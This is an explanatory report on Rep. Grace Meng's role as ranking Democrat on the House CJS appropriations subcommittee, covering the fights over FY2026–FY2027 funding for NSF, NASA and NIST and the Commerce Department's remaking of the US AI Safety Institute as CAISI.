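# Grace Meng and House Democrats on Science Cuts and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

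## Meng's role, the budget process and the renamed AI center

Grace Meng, a Democrat, has represented Queens, New York, in the US House of Representatives since 2013. In January 2025 she became the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS). The subcommittee drafts the yearly budgets of federal science agencies including NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. Through much of 2025, Meng and other House Democrats fought the Trump administration and the Republican majority over cuts to those agencies.

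In June of the same year, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small office at NIST created during the Biden administration, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's budget pays for the center, so the members of Congress who write that budget could use it to influence the change.

### The subcommittee and its senior Democrat

The House Appropriations Committee divides the government's yearly spending among twelve subcommittees. The Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) subcommittee covers the Commerce and Justice Departments, NASA, NSF and several smaller bodies, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. Its bill pays for the FBI, federal prisons, weather forecasts, moon missions and NIST's laboratories, which all compete for the same money. In the House's bill for FY2026 (the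 budget year from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026), the total fell by 2.8% but prisons gained about $513 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025).

Meng announced her selection on 15 January 2025 in *MENG Named as TOP Democrat on Appropriations Subcommittee* (2025), a release from her office. She had sat on the Appropriations Committee since 2017. The House Appropriations Committee's page for the previous Congress lists her predecessor, Matt Cartwright of Pennsylvania, as ranking member and Meng as the next Democrat. Cartwright had lost his seat, Zhang reported in *Congress Selects New Top Appropriators for Science Agencies* (2025), an article for the American Institute of Physics. Zhang also noted that Meng had previously argued for more NSF money and had won a 2022 award from the Science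 Coalition, a nonprofit that promotes federally funded research. In her announcement, Meng talked mostly about policing, supply chains, prices and federal money for Queens.

A ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee or subcommittee. Meng can question witnesses at hearings and offer amendments when the committee debates a bill. She can also sign the dissenting views, the minority's written objections printed at the end of the committee's report. She cannot set the funding levels in the majority's draft, which the chairman, Hal Rogers of Kentucky, brings forward. Republicans hold eight seats on the subcommittee to the Democrats' five, so they win any vote that splits by party.

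Meng's leverage is greatest at the end of the process, because most bills need 60 votes to close debate in the Senate and Republicans do not have 60 seats there. A final spending bill therefore normally needs some Democratic support, which lets the minority's appropriators bargain over its text. The House passed the FY2025 spending bill 217 to 213, with no amendments considered on the floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025). The Senate first had to close debate, which it did by 62 to 38, and then passed the bill 54 to 46.

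### The FY2026 budget, stage by stage

The yearly budget cycle begins with the president's nonbinding request. The White House released its FY2026 request in May 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *House appropriator sees room for improvement in NASA funding for 2027*, a repost of a news report. The subcommittees then call agency heads to defend the figures. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified before CJS on 5 June.

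The next step is markup, the meeting at which members debate, amend and vote on a bill. The CJS subcommittee held its markup on 15 July. Space Foundation's *House Committee on Appropriations Subcommittee Markup* puts the bill at $76.824 billion. Space Foundation's *U.S. House Appropriations Committee Full Committee Markup* (2025) reports that the full committee approved the bill 34 to 28 on 10 September. Meng spoke against the cuts to research and education programs. The committee also adopted a Democratic amendment that day, with backing from both parties, in support of the climate laboratories of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

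By then the Senate Appropriations Committee had approved its own version, about $3 billion larger. Congress missed the 1 October start of the budget year, and a stopgap law later funded agencies until 30 January 2026 at the latest, according to Legilist's summary. On 5 January the House committee released the text of a package that joined the CJS bill to two others, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science*. President Trump signed the package on 23 January, as House Appropriations Committee Republicans announced in *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

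In the summer and autumn, Meng attacked the September bill, H.R. 5342. The law is H.R. 6938, a different text agreed with the Senate, so each cut in the earlier bill has to be checked individually to see whether it remained in the law.

### Bill text and report language

Each of these bills also comes with a companion document, which matters more for CAISI because the bill itself appropriates money in large sums. Congress' *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024), for instance, provides a single sum of $1.08 billion for Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), the account that pays for NIST's laboratories and its AI work. The account's paragraph sets aside only $222.8 million of that for particular uses, all of it for earmarks, the local projects that individual members request, and has no line for AI.

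The more detailed breakdown of funding appears in two other kinds of document. A committee report accompanies a bill out of committee and sets out how the committee wants agencies to spend the money. A joint explanatory statement does the same for the final House–Senate agreement, and the FY2026 statement includes up to $10 million for CAISI.

Directions of this sort are not ordinarily law by themselves. Agencies mostly follow them because the same committee writes next year's bill. In its FY2026 report, the House Appropriations Committee described the arrangement for moving money between programs as "based on comity between the Congress and the Executive Branch". The committee warned that if this comity ends, it may write its program limits into the statute and take away the agencies' room to shift funds.

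Congress never passed a regular CJS bill for FY2025 and instead extended FY2024 funding levels. According to the Congressional Research Service, the extension came with no explanatory statement, and the committee reports on the unfinished FY2025 bills did not apply to it. So when Commerce remade AISI as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, NIST had no new instructions from Congress on how to divide its FY2025 money.

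### From AISI to CAISI

President Biden established AISI in November 2023, according to NBC News Clone's *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*, a copy of an NBC News report. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes an office that worked to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them. It depended on the cooperation of leading AI companies, which had volunteered to share details of their models, and it had no power to license or forbid anything.

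Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes "plans to reform" the institute, and Lutnick gave a political reason: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." That evening he told an audience in Washington that the new center would be a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The network, which hosted the event, wrote that Trump was closing the institute. The department described the change as "transforming" the institute, which better fits the task list it published.

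Much of the list involves testing. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would help write guidelines on the security of AI systems and work with other agencies, including the Defense and Energy Departments, on evaluation methods. The center would stay inside NIST, as NIST (2025) repeated in its announcement to staff and partners that month.

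The aims around the testing changed considerably more. The Commerce Department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That wording leaves less room for speculative or social harms. CAISI was also to become industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. It was to assess foreign rivals' AI systems, look for backdoors and hostile influence in them, and track the state of international competition. The center would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a task closer to trade policy than to measurement science.

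In a later bulletin, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations of models before their release. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier testing partnerships to match Lutnick's directions.

The center has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same six tasks as the June 2025 statement, but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the president's preferred term. The center's line of command has also changed. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described a center with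 no permanent leader whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The fifteen-day notice rule

Lutnick could remake the office by announcement because no statute defined it. A House bill to put the center into law came only later, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported in June 2026 that it had just cleared committee. The CJS appropriations act did, however, contain one standing condition that bears on this kind of change.

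Section 505 of the FY2024 act restricts reprogramming, or shifting money within an account to a use other than the one Congress approved. It lists eight kinds of change, the fifth of which is any reprogramming that "reorganizes or renames offices, programs, or activities". An agency must notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 15 days before spending money through such a reprogramming. The section's wording gives the committees no veto, but 15 days is enough time to object, ask for a briefing or start drafting a restriction.

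The FY2024 rule still applied in June 2025. Congress' *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025), which Trump signed on 15 March, funded agencies under the conditions of the previous year's acts until 30 September 2025. Its section on coverage changes or drops several numbered provisions of the CJS act, but not Section 505.

If the conversion counted as a reprogramming and took effect on the day of the announcement, notice was due by 19 May. Both conditions are uncertain, because a new name and mission do not necessarily move money between programs, and "plans to reform" may mean the change was to take effect later. Neither the department's statement nor NIST's announcement mentions a notice, but this is weak evidence that none was sent, since agencies send these notices to the committees by letter and have no reason to announce them publicly. It is unclear whether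 Commerce sent one, and this evidence gives no grounds for alleging a breach.

### The hearing of 5 June 2025

Lutnick appeared before the subcommittee two days after the announcement, which gave Meng the chance to raise these issues. Her prepared statement was largely about information the subcommittee had not received. Meng (2025), in *Ranking Member Meng Remarks at Fiscal Year 2026 Department of Commerce Budget*, said that the subcommittee was still waiting for the complete details of the budget request it had met to discuss and the full details of the department's FY2025 operating plan, which shows how it means to spend its money program by program. Meng called the plan more than a month overdue. She was right, since the March law gave Commerce 45 days, which ran out on 29 April.

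Meng said that in most cases the subcommittee had learned of the administration's actions "not from the Department itself, but from news media reporting" and from the recipients of grants and contracts. As examples, she cited money that had been delayed or frozen, often in her view in violation of the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which limits the executive's power to withhold funds that Congress has appropriated. She added that the members had heard from many federal workers dismissed without good justification.

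Meng called it unacceptable that the administration was withholding FY2025 money that Congress had designated as emergency funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the March law makes such money available only if the president also designates it as an emergency, and he must do so for all of it or none. Meng could fairly criticize Trump's refusal to do so, but the law allowed it.

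The longest part of the statement concerned the National Weather Service, which had lost hundreds of meteorologists and other staff and had just received permission to hire 126. Meng also objected to the plan to end funding for the Economic Development Administration and the Minority Business Development Agency, both of which Lutnick had told senators he would keep. She brought up NIST only indirectly, through the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a program in NIST's budget that helps small and medium-sized manufacturers. The administration wanted to stop funding that program.

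Meng's statement does not mention AISI or CAISI. Its line about news reports refers to grants and contracts, and nothing in the text connects it to the AI center or the announcement of 3 June. She ended by saying she hoped the bill due before the subcommittee the following month would reject "these extreme cuts".

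## Meng's case against the science cuts and the Republican answer

The bill that the full Appropriations Committee took up on 10 September 2025 made large cuts to science, though smaller than the president had requested. It gave NSF $7 billion, 23% less than in FY2025, and cut NASA's science account by $1.33 billion. Meng (2025), in *Ranking Member Meng’s Remarks at the Full Committee Markup*, called this part of the bill "perhaps most shortsighted of all".

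### The argument of September 2025

Meng's argument was mainly economic. She said that research drives American innovation and that the country's technological leadership and competitiveness depend on it. The United States would fall behind, she argued, if Congress cut research while other countries pushed ahead. She expected the harm to last because the bill also cut the programs that train scientists and engineers, who will shape whether the country "continues to be a leader or becomes a follower". She wanted Congress to spend more on science.

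Meng said NSF would lose more than $2 billion and NASA science more than $1.3 billion, and both figures match the committee's. She also accused Republicans of "massive cuts" to NIST, which she said helps industry solve technical problems and works on quantum technology and AI. The majority's summary showed NIST's total funding going up, so that charge needs to be checked separately.

Meng did not estimate how much the cuts would reduce growth or jobs, and she gave no figures for research spending abroad. Her speech is therefore better evidence for the size of the cuts than for their effects.

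Her most dramatic claim was that NSF's programs in STEM education (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) faced "nearly total decimation". The bill abolished NSF's separate education account and moved its work into the main research account, as the White House had asked. The education account held about $1.17 billion in FY2025, calculated by subtraction from figures in the House Appropriations Committee's report. The bill also cut the research account by $804 million, so combined funding for research and education fell by almost $2 billion, or 24%.

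The committee named education programs it wanted NSF to continue, including $26 million for tribal colleges and $5.5 million for students in coal counties, but its written directions set no total for education. NSF could have protected more education programs by cutting research grants further, so "nearly total decimation" was partly a prediction about how the agency would divide a smaller budget.

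Two days after the markup, the committee filed its report with dissenting views signed by Meng and Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the full committee. Meng and DeLauro repeated the science passage almost word for word and also cited a 17% cut to NASA's aeronautics research. They objected to a 26% cut for NSF's inspector general, the office that audits the agency's grants and contracts, and argued that the government would lose more to waste than it saved.

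The dissent's fuller scientific argument was about climate. DeLauro and Meng wrote that studying climate change helps scientists predict hurricanes, wildfires and floods, and they cited NOAA's count of 27 disasters in 2024 that each cost at least $1 billion, for a total of $182.7 billion. The bill cut funding for NASA's Earth science and barred NSF from spending on the Global Change Research Program. Here DeLauro and Meng explained how the research could save money, which they did not do in their competitiveness argument. Neither member estimated how much of the $182.7 billion better forecasts would prevent.

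DeLauro and Meng ended with the dispute over whether the administration would spend what Congress provided. In late August 2025, 34 days before the budget year ended, the president asked Congress to cancel some funds, and his budget office froze the money so that it would expire. DeLauro and Meng called this unlawful. They argued that a specific amount appropriated by Congress is a minimum as well as a maximum unless the law says otherwise. They did not apply this argument to NSF, but it is relevant there too, because a larger NSF budget does little for researchers if the White House can let the money lapse.

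### How much of the Democratic case was about science

Three of the 29 paragraphs in Meng's September speech are about science. Eight are about prices, jobs and business programs, and another eight are about policing, violence and the Justice Department's inspector general. Meng gave legal aid its own paragraph, warning that nearly 3 million fewer people would get help with legal problems, including more than 8,500 in her district. She introduced the cost of living with the words "most importantly", though she called the science cuts the most shortsighted.

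The dissent has a similar balance. It discusses law enforcement first, and of its roughly twenty paragraphs, one covers research funding in general and four cover climate. One of the eleven bullet points in the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' fact sheet on the bill covers science, and it mentions NASA and NSF but not NIST.

### The Republican case

In its report, the Republican-led committee recognized NSF's "vital role" in American research leadership and told the agency to prioritize national security work, including AI and quantum computing. It also matched the president's request of $25 million for a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power and data for AI.

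Republicans said they were making the cuts because government had grown too large. The committee acknowledged that it was reducing "many agencies with important missions" but wrote that Congress had to reverse unsustainable growth immediately. It added that some programs had become slush funds and social justice initiatives, though its opening statement gave no example from NSF. In its summary, *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2025), the House Appropriations Committee's majority promised to return agencies to their "core missions" and to spend less on "reckless climate change efforts".

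The increases reflect Republican priorities. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, would gain 59%, largely to counter China. The Drug Enforcement Administration would gain about $247 million, and grants for state and local law enforcement would gain about $461 million.

According to the summary's totals, the science agencies lost $2.06 billion compared with FY2025, all of it from NSF, because NASA's total stayed level. The Commerce Department lost $264 million, the smaller related agencies lost $274 million and the Justice Department gained $408 million. These other changes nearly cancel out, so NSF's loss equals about 94% of the bill's net reduction. Republicans nonetheless presented the bill as restraint across the government. Meng did not mention NSF's share of the reduction, though doing so would have strengthened her case.

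Republicans had a better answer when they compared the bill with the president's request. Trump had asked for only $3.9 billion for NSF, and the House bill provided $3.1 billion more. In their own summary, House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the whole bill $13.5 billion above the request. Meng's speech compared the bill only with FY2025, which is the right comparison for what universities and laboratories would lose but doesn't show how far House Republicans had moved away from the White House.

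The Senate Appropriations Committee had already approved a bill in July, by 19 votes to 10, that senators said would give NSF $9 billion (Axios, 2025). Republicans led that committee too, so the party disagreed over the House's cut to NSF.

### NASA: a level total and less science

NASA's budget shows how both parties could describe the same bill accurately and reach opposite conclusions. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, calculated from the committee's figures.

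| | FY2025 | President's request | House bill | House change from FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA total | 24.84 | 18.81 | 24.84 | none |
| Science | 7.33 | 3.91 | 6.00 | −1.33 |
| Exploration | about 7.7 | 8.31 | 9.72 | about +2.0 |
| Aeronautics | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.16 |

The committee's report lists the increase in exploration funding as $2.5 billion, which looks like a misprint. The cuts it lists in NASA's other accounts come to about $1.9 billion, so exploration could have gained only about $2 billion with NASA's total budget flat.

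The science cut equaled roughly two-thirds of that gain. Exploration pays for Artemis, the program to return astronauts to the Moon, including its rocket, crew capsule and landers. Rogers defended this spending as a way to stay ahead of China, Space Foundation reported. Dale Strong of Alabama, the subcommittee's vice chairman, also praised the bill. His district includes the Marshall Space Flight Center, where many of the 6,000 federal workers depend on Artemis.

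Republicans cited competition with China to defend some science spending as well. The committee set aside $300 million for Mars Sample Return, a mission to bring Martian rock to Earth, and noted that China plans to launch its own version in 2028. The White House wanted to end the mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Approve FY2026 Budget for NASA*. At the markup, the committee also adopted an amendment that both parties had agreed on in advance, with language supporting the Chandra X-ray telescope and the Juno probe at Jupiter.

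Meng said that the cut to NASA science would make the United States fall behind in space exploration and climate science. Her warning is more convincing for climate research, because the bill added about $2 billion for human spaceflight. Both parties wanted to outcompete other countries, but Republicans thought a Moon landing would help more than the research Meng wanted to protect.

### The same fight a year later

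For FY2027, the House again proposed almost the same amounts, with $7 billion for NSF and roughly $6 billion for NASA science, cuts of 20% and 18%, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). NSF's cut was smaller than the year before only because the FY2026 law gave the agency somewhat less than it received in FY2025.

At the subcommittee markup on 30 April 2026, Meng reused much of her earlier speech. Meng (2026), in *Ranking Member Meng Remarks*, put the cuts at more than $1.7 billion for NSF and nearly $1.3 billion for NASA science. She also made a new argument, that the world's best researchers had come to the United States for decades but the country was now "beginning to lose our own scientific talent" because of the administration's attacks on science and universities.

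This argument goes beyond the 2025 speech because Congress can restore a grant program the following year but cannot easily bring back a scientist who has moved abroad. However, Meng did not say how many scientists had left, and she blamed the administration's conduct in general, so the bill's critics would still have to show how much the cuts would add to the departures.

She also changed her description of NIST. In 2025 she praised its work on "technologies like quantum and artificial intelligence", but in April 2026 she spoke only of "emerging technologies". Meng (2026), in *Commerce, Justice, Science Appropriations Subcommittee Ranking Member Grace Meng Delivers Opening Remarks*, said "new technologies" in the full committee on 13 May. She did not mention AI in either 2026 speech. The new wording may be only an edit, and it does not establish a change of policy.

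In her May speech, Meng repeated most of the April text and added objections to a "huge cut" in NASA's Earth science and to cuts in NOAA's climate research. She also complained that the bill weakened transparency measures Congress had enacted for FY2026. Science was a small part of both speeches, which focused mainly on guns, violence and the cost of living.

The Republican answer changed little. The bill's total fell by $670 million from FY2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Rogers again talked about staying ahead of China in space, and Tom Cole of Oklahoma, who chairs the full committee, said the bill continued to support research and discovery. Republicans also pointed to more money for the National Weather Service. E&E News' *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA,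 science cuts* described a bill that supported weather forecasting while "slashing climate research and other science programs".

### Amendments and recorded votes

Committee members can demand a recorded vote on an amendment, which makes each member's position public. In September 2025, Meng used one to try to strike Section 543, which barred the government from enforcing a rule on untraceable "ghost" guns. The amendment failed 27 to 33, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2025).

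The House Appropriations Committee took at least 17 recorded votes that day. Democrats forced votes on a review of crime victims' rights, settlements with participants in the January 6 attack, deportation proceedings against veterans, and records from the Epstein case. Republicans forced votes too, and the committee voted 31 to 26 for an amendment by Andrew Clyde of Georgia that removed $12.5 million reserved for historically Black, Hispanic-serving and tribal colleges under the Violence Against Women Act.

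In one Democratic amendment indirectly related to science funding, Joe Morelle of New York proposed more money for the inspectors general at NSF, NASA and the Justice Department and tried to stop the transfer of a space shuttle to Texas. Rogers objected that Morelle had proposed no savings to pay for the audits, SpacePolicyOnline reported, and the amendment failed 27 to 33. These are only some of the day's votes, so a Democrat may still have sought one on NSF's budget.

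Democrats did win an amendment on NOAA's laboratories that day, led by Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida with another Democrat and two Republicans. *Amendment to Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026*, by Wasserman Schultz, Alford and colleagues, directs NOAA to "avoid closures, consolidations, or eliminations". The directive is an instruction in the committee report, so it is not binding, and it added no money. Cusick (2025), in *House panel protects NOAA labs, research from Trump cuts*, nevertheless described the amendment as prohibiting closures.

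The House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) lists all 21 roll-call votes the committee held on the FY2027 bill on 13 May 2026. Twenty were on amendments, all proposed by Democrats, and the last, 32 to 28, sent the bill to the House.

| Subject | Democratic amendments, with votes for and against |
|---|---|
| Tariffs and economic aid | DeLauro, study of the tariffs' effects, 26–32; Torres, $4.32 billion for disaster-related aid, 27–31; Mrvan, $285.5 million for trade and economic development, 26–31 |
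| Guns and violence | Wasserman Schultz, firearms and domestic abusers, 28–31; Morelle, report on oversight of gun dealers, 27–33; Dean, $200 million for violence prevention, 28–33 |
| Justice Department and prisons | DeLauro, $30 million for anti-corruption prosecutors, 25–29; Aguilar, no federal prison on Alcatraz, 27–31; Torres, prison services for traffickers, 27–31; Torres, publication of pardon information, 27–32 |
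| Civil rights and privacy | Pocan, protected speech, 27–32; Watson Coleman, employment discrimination, 26–31; Underwood, employment data, 28–33; Espaillat, purchases of personal data, adopted 32–25 |
| Energy | Levin, canceled offshore wind leases, 26–33 |
| Motions to strike a numbered section | Frankel, 578, 27–33; Espaillat, 543, 27–30; Dean, 561, 27–33; Escobar, 580, 25–31; Ivey, 588, 26–32 |

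None of the descriptions mentions NIST, NSF, NASA or CAISI. The vote list identifies the five motions to strike only by section number, although Section 543 was again probably the ghost-gun provision.

Democrats sought more money in four of the recorded amendments, for anti-corruption prosecutors, disaster aid, violence prevention, and trade and economic development. None of the four would have restored science funding, even though Meng had again called those cuts the most shortsighted. Cost may partly explain this, since reversing the NSF cut would have taken $1.7 billion, far more than any of the four except the disaster aid, which Norma Torres of California offered as emergency spending.

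The committee also adopted six amendments by voice vote, which does not record individual positions. The four from Democrats dealt with small businesses, crime victims, trafficking survivors and legal assistance. Rogers's bipartisan package of changes could have included language on science, as the 2025 package did, and the majority's list omits amendments that were withdrawn or defeated by voice vote. The record therefore shows no roll call that Democrats forced on science funding, but they may still have raised the matter.

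Meng's successful amendment directed the commerce secretary to help small businesses recover money they had lost to tariffs. *House Republicans Pass Funding Bill that Weakens the Economy* (2026), from House Appropriations Committee Democrats, called the tariffs unlawful. The majority's list did not mention the tariffs and described the amendment as reinforcing the secretary's work to support small businesses.

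## Whether the House bill cut NIST, and what Congress enacted

Meng's charge that the House bill made "massive cuts" to NIST seems to conflict with the House Appropriations Committee's report, which recommended $1,279.8 million for the agency, $122.8 million more than in FY2025. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, had already reported in July that House lawmakers were raising NIST's budget. Separating out the earmarks can reconcile Meng's account with the committee's.

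### The earmarks in the House bill

All of NIST's increase was in STRS, its laboratory account, which rose from $857.2 million to $980 million. The bill left funding for NIST's manufacturing programs and construction nearly unchanged. But $271.6 million of the new STRS total was for "Scientific and Technical Research Projects", the committee's label for earmarks. NIST oversees this money, but outside organizations spend it.

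Excluding earmarks, the House bill gave STRS $708.4 million, about $149 million or 17% less than in FY2025. The president had requested $708.7 million, so House Republicans came within about $250,000 of his figure for NIST's own research and then added the earmarks.

This comparison depends on the FY2025 figure containing no earmarks, and it contained none. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) explains that the March 2025 law removed the FY2024 earmarks from STRS, which lowered the account from $1.08 billion to $857.2 million. All of the remaining money was for NIST's own programs.

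The missing earmarks also made FY2025 an unusually low base for comparison. The House bill's $980 million was 9% below the FY2024 level, even though it contained more earmarks.

Meng was therefore right that the bill cut NIST's research, although "massive" is a strong word for a 17% cut to one account. Excluding earmarks, the cut to the whole agency was about 13%. She did not mention that NIST's total increased, or that House Republicans kept $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which she had defended before Lutnick in June.

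The Republican figures were accurate too, but anyone reading only the totals would have thought NIST's laboratories were gaining money. MeriTalk's report, for example, mentioned nearly $273 million for community projects but did not subtract it, and put the STRS increase at $237 million, almost twice the committee's figure.

Meng's charge is weakest on AI, one of the two fields she named when she praised NIST. The committee told NIST to spend at least as much on AI research as it had in FY2025, and set aside $54 million for quantum information science. If NIST had followed those instructions, the cut would have fallen more heavily on its other work.

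### The law of January 2026

House and Senate negotiators settled on different figures in December. The House passed their agreement 397 to 28 on 8 January 2026, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15 a week later, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The White House supported the agreement, although it gave the science agencies far more than the president had requested.

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The enacted NIST figures come from the joint explanatory statement, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published as *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The rows without earmarks are calculated from the published totals.

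| | FY2025 | President's request | House bill | Enacted FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,156.9 | 833.4 | 1,279.8 | 1,847.1 |
| NIST without earmarks | 1,156.9 | 833.4 | 1,008.2 | 1,183.9 |
| STRS | 857.2 | 708.7 | 980.0 | 1,249.2 |
| STRS without earmarks | 857.2 | 708.7 | 708.4 | 843.9 |
| NSF | about 9,060 | about 3,900 | 7,000 | 8,750 |
| NASA science | about 7,330 | about 3,910 | about 6,000 | 7,250 |

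NIST's total budget rose 60% from FY2025, but nearly all of the increase was earmarks. Congress put $405.3 million in earmarks in the STRS account and $257.9 million in the construction account, for buildings outside NIST. Together, these earmarks made up 36% of the agency's budget.

The rest of the budget grew by about 2% because Congress raised the money for NIST's own buildings from $87.8 million to $128 million, but STRS without earmarks fell by 1.5%. The laboratories avoided most of the cut in the House bill, but they did not share in the large increase in NIST's total budget.

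The total now favored Democrats. Their summary of the law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, credits it with $1.25 billion for research advances in fields such as AI and quantum science, but about a third of that sum was earmarks. Federal Budget IQ's figure of a $392 million increase has the same problem, since it matches the rise in STRS, and the earmarks in that account exceeded the whole rise.

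NSF received $8.75 billion, about 3% less than in FY2025. Its main research account stayed level at $7.18 billion, so the cut was mostly to education. Congress kept the separate education account but gave it $938 million, roughly a fifth less than the year before.

The negotiators also limited cuts to any NSF research directorate, one of the agency's main divisions, to 5% of its FY2024 funding. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association that lobbies for social science, called this an important development. Without the limit, the administration could have accepted the total for research and still cut deeply into fields it disliked. The limit did not cover the education account.

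NASA's science budget ended about 1% below FY2025. The House had planned to give human exploration about $9.7 billion, but the final law gave it $7.78 billion, only $117 million more than in FY2025. The roughly $1.9 billion cut from the House's exploration figure more than covered the $1.25 billion that negotiators added to its science figure. NASA's total fell by about $400 million.

Congress reversed most of the House bill's deep cuts, which Meng had attacked in September. It restored about 85% of the cut to NSF, 94% of the cut to NASA science and 91% of the cut to STRS (excluding earmarks).

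### Who could claim the result

House Appropriations Committee Democrats said the law rejected the administration's "anti-science agenda" and provided strong funding for research and STEM education. Their claim is fair for research, but the STEM education account shrank, so its funding was strong only compared with the president's plan to end it. They also took credit for the $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, but the House Republican bill had included the same amount. Senate Democrats said they had also defeated more than 90 Republican policy restrictions, some of them on climate research.

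The agreement also brought the transparency measures that Meng later accused the next House bill of weakening. The joint explanatory statement contains several rules that fit this description:

- Each agency had to send the committees a spending plan, signed by its head, within 45 days.
- Agencies had to give 45 days' notice of mass layoffs, where the House report had asked for 30.
- Agencies needed the committees' approval before cutting or reprogramming any program named in the statement or in the two committee reports.

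These rules address Meng's complaints to Lutnick in June 2025 about missing information. The 45-day deadline for spending plans was not new, and Commerce had missed it that spring. The approval rule went further than the notice required by Section 505, but it lacked the force of law because it appeared only in the explanatory statement.

There is a strong case for crediting the Senate with the higher science figures. Its Republican-led Appropriations Committee reported a bill on 17 July 2025 that gave the science agencies $33.91 billion, almost exactly their FY2025 level, according to the Congressional Research Service. Meng's September speech came nearly two months later, so it could not have influenced that number. The final law gave those agencies about $33.2 billion, as calculated from the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science,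 and Related Agencies (CJS)*. That was about two-thirds of the way from the House's total to the Senate's.

Only 28 House members and 15 senators opposed the law, so most Republicans in both chambers must have voted for it. Republican leaders also defended it in terms close to Meng's. Tom Cole, whose committee had approved the House bill, which had lower funding, said the agreement supported American research to counter China's growing investment in basic science. Federal Budget IQ gave the credit to negotiations with the Senate and noted that the bill had lacked bipartisan support in the House.

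Democrats still had leverage through the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which probably helped keep the final figures near the Senate's and remove policy restrictions that House Republicans wanted. How much of this was due to Meng is unclear because the bargaining was private and the published agreement does not show who asked for what.

### The FY2027 bills and the stopgap

The president again asked for deep cuts for FY2027, requesting $22.8 billion for the science agencies, 31% less than Congress had just enacted. House Republicans proposed more than the president did, but they again proposed $7 billion for NSF.

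Published totals for NIST in the House's FY2027 bill conflict, and a total alone would not show whether the laboratories gained or lost funding. Earmarks inflated NIST's FY2026 total so much that a House bill could cut it by hundreds of millions of dollars and still give the laboratories more. STRS funding without earmarks, which was $843.9 million in FY2026, is a more useful basis for comparison.

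The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own text on 12 November. The committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup", so its figures are a bargaining position that senators could still change. The committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $8.8 billion for NSF and $24.9 billion for NASA, both slightly above FY2026.

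The same summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST, about 40% below the FY2026 total. It does not separate out earmarks, but NIST's funding for its own work and buildings would fall by about 3% or more even if the draft contained no earmarks for the agency. That funding was $1.184 billion in FY2026, and a total that rounds to $1.1 billion is less than $1.15 billion. Any earmarks in the total would make the cut deeper. The cut could fall on construction, so the Senate would not necessarily be cutting the laboratories.

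Congress has not finished either bill. On 1 September the House passed a stopgap that funds the government through 11 December (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). By the end of November, lawmakers expected to need another stopgap (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The administration had reportedly suggested an extension to 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Without an extension, agencies would face their third funding lapse of 2026.

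*Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, noted that neither the amounts nor the protective language was settled. A stopgap could also distort NIST's figures again. If Congress eventually extended FY2026 funding for the full year and dropped the earmarks, as it did in FY2025, NIST's total would fall by $663 million with no cut to its own programs.

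On 19 November Meng criticized Republicans for leaving Washington early. "We should be passing appropriations bills", she wrote in a post that Votewiser's *Grace Meng NY Democratic Representative* reproduces.

### The new House majority

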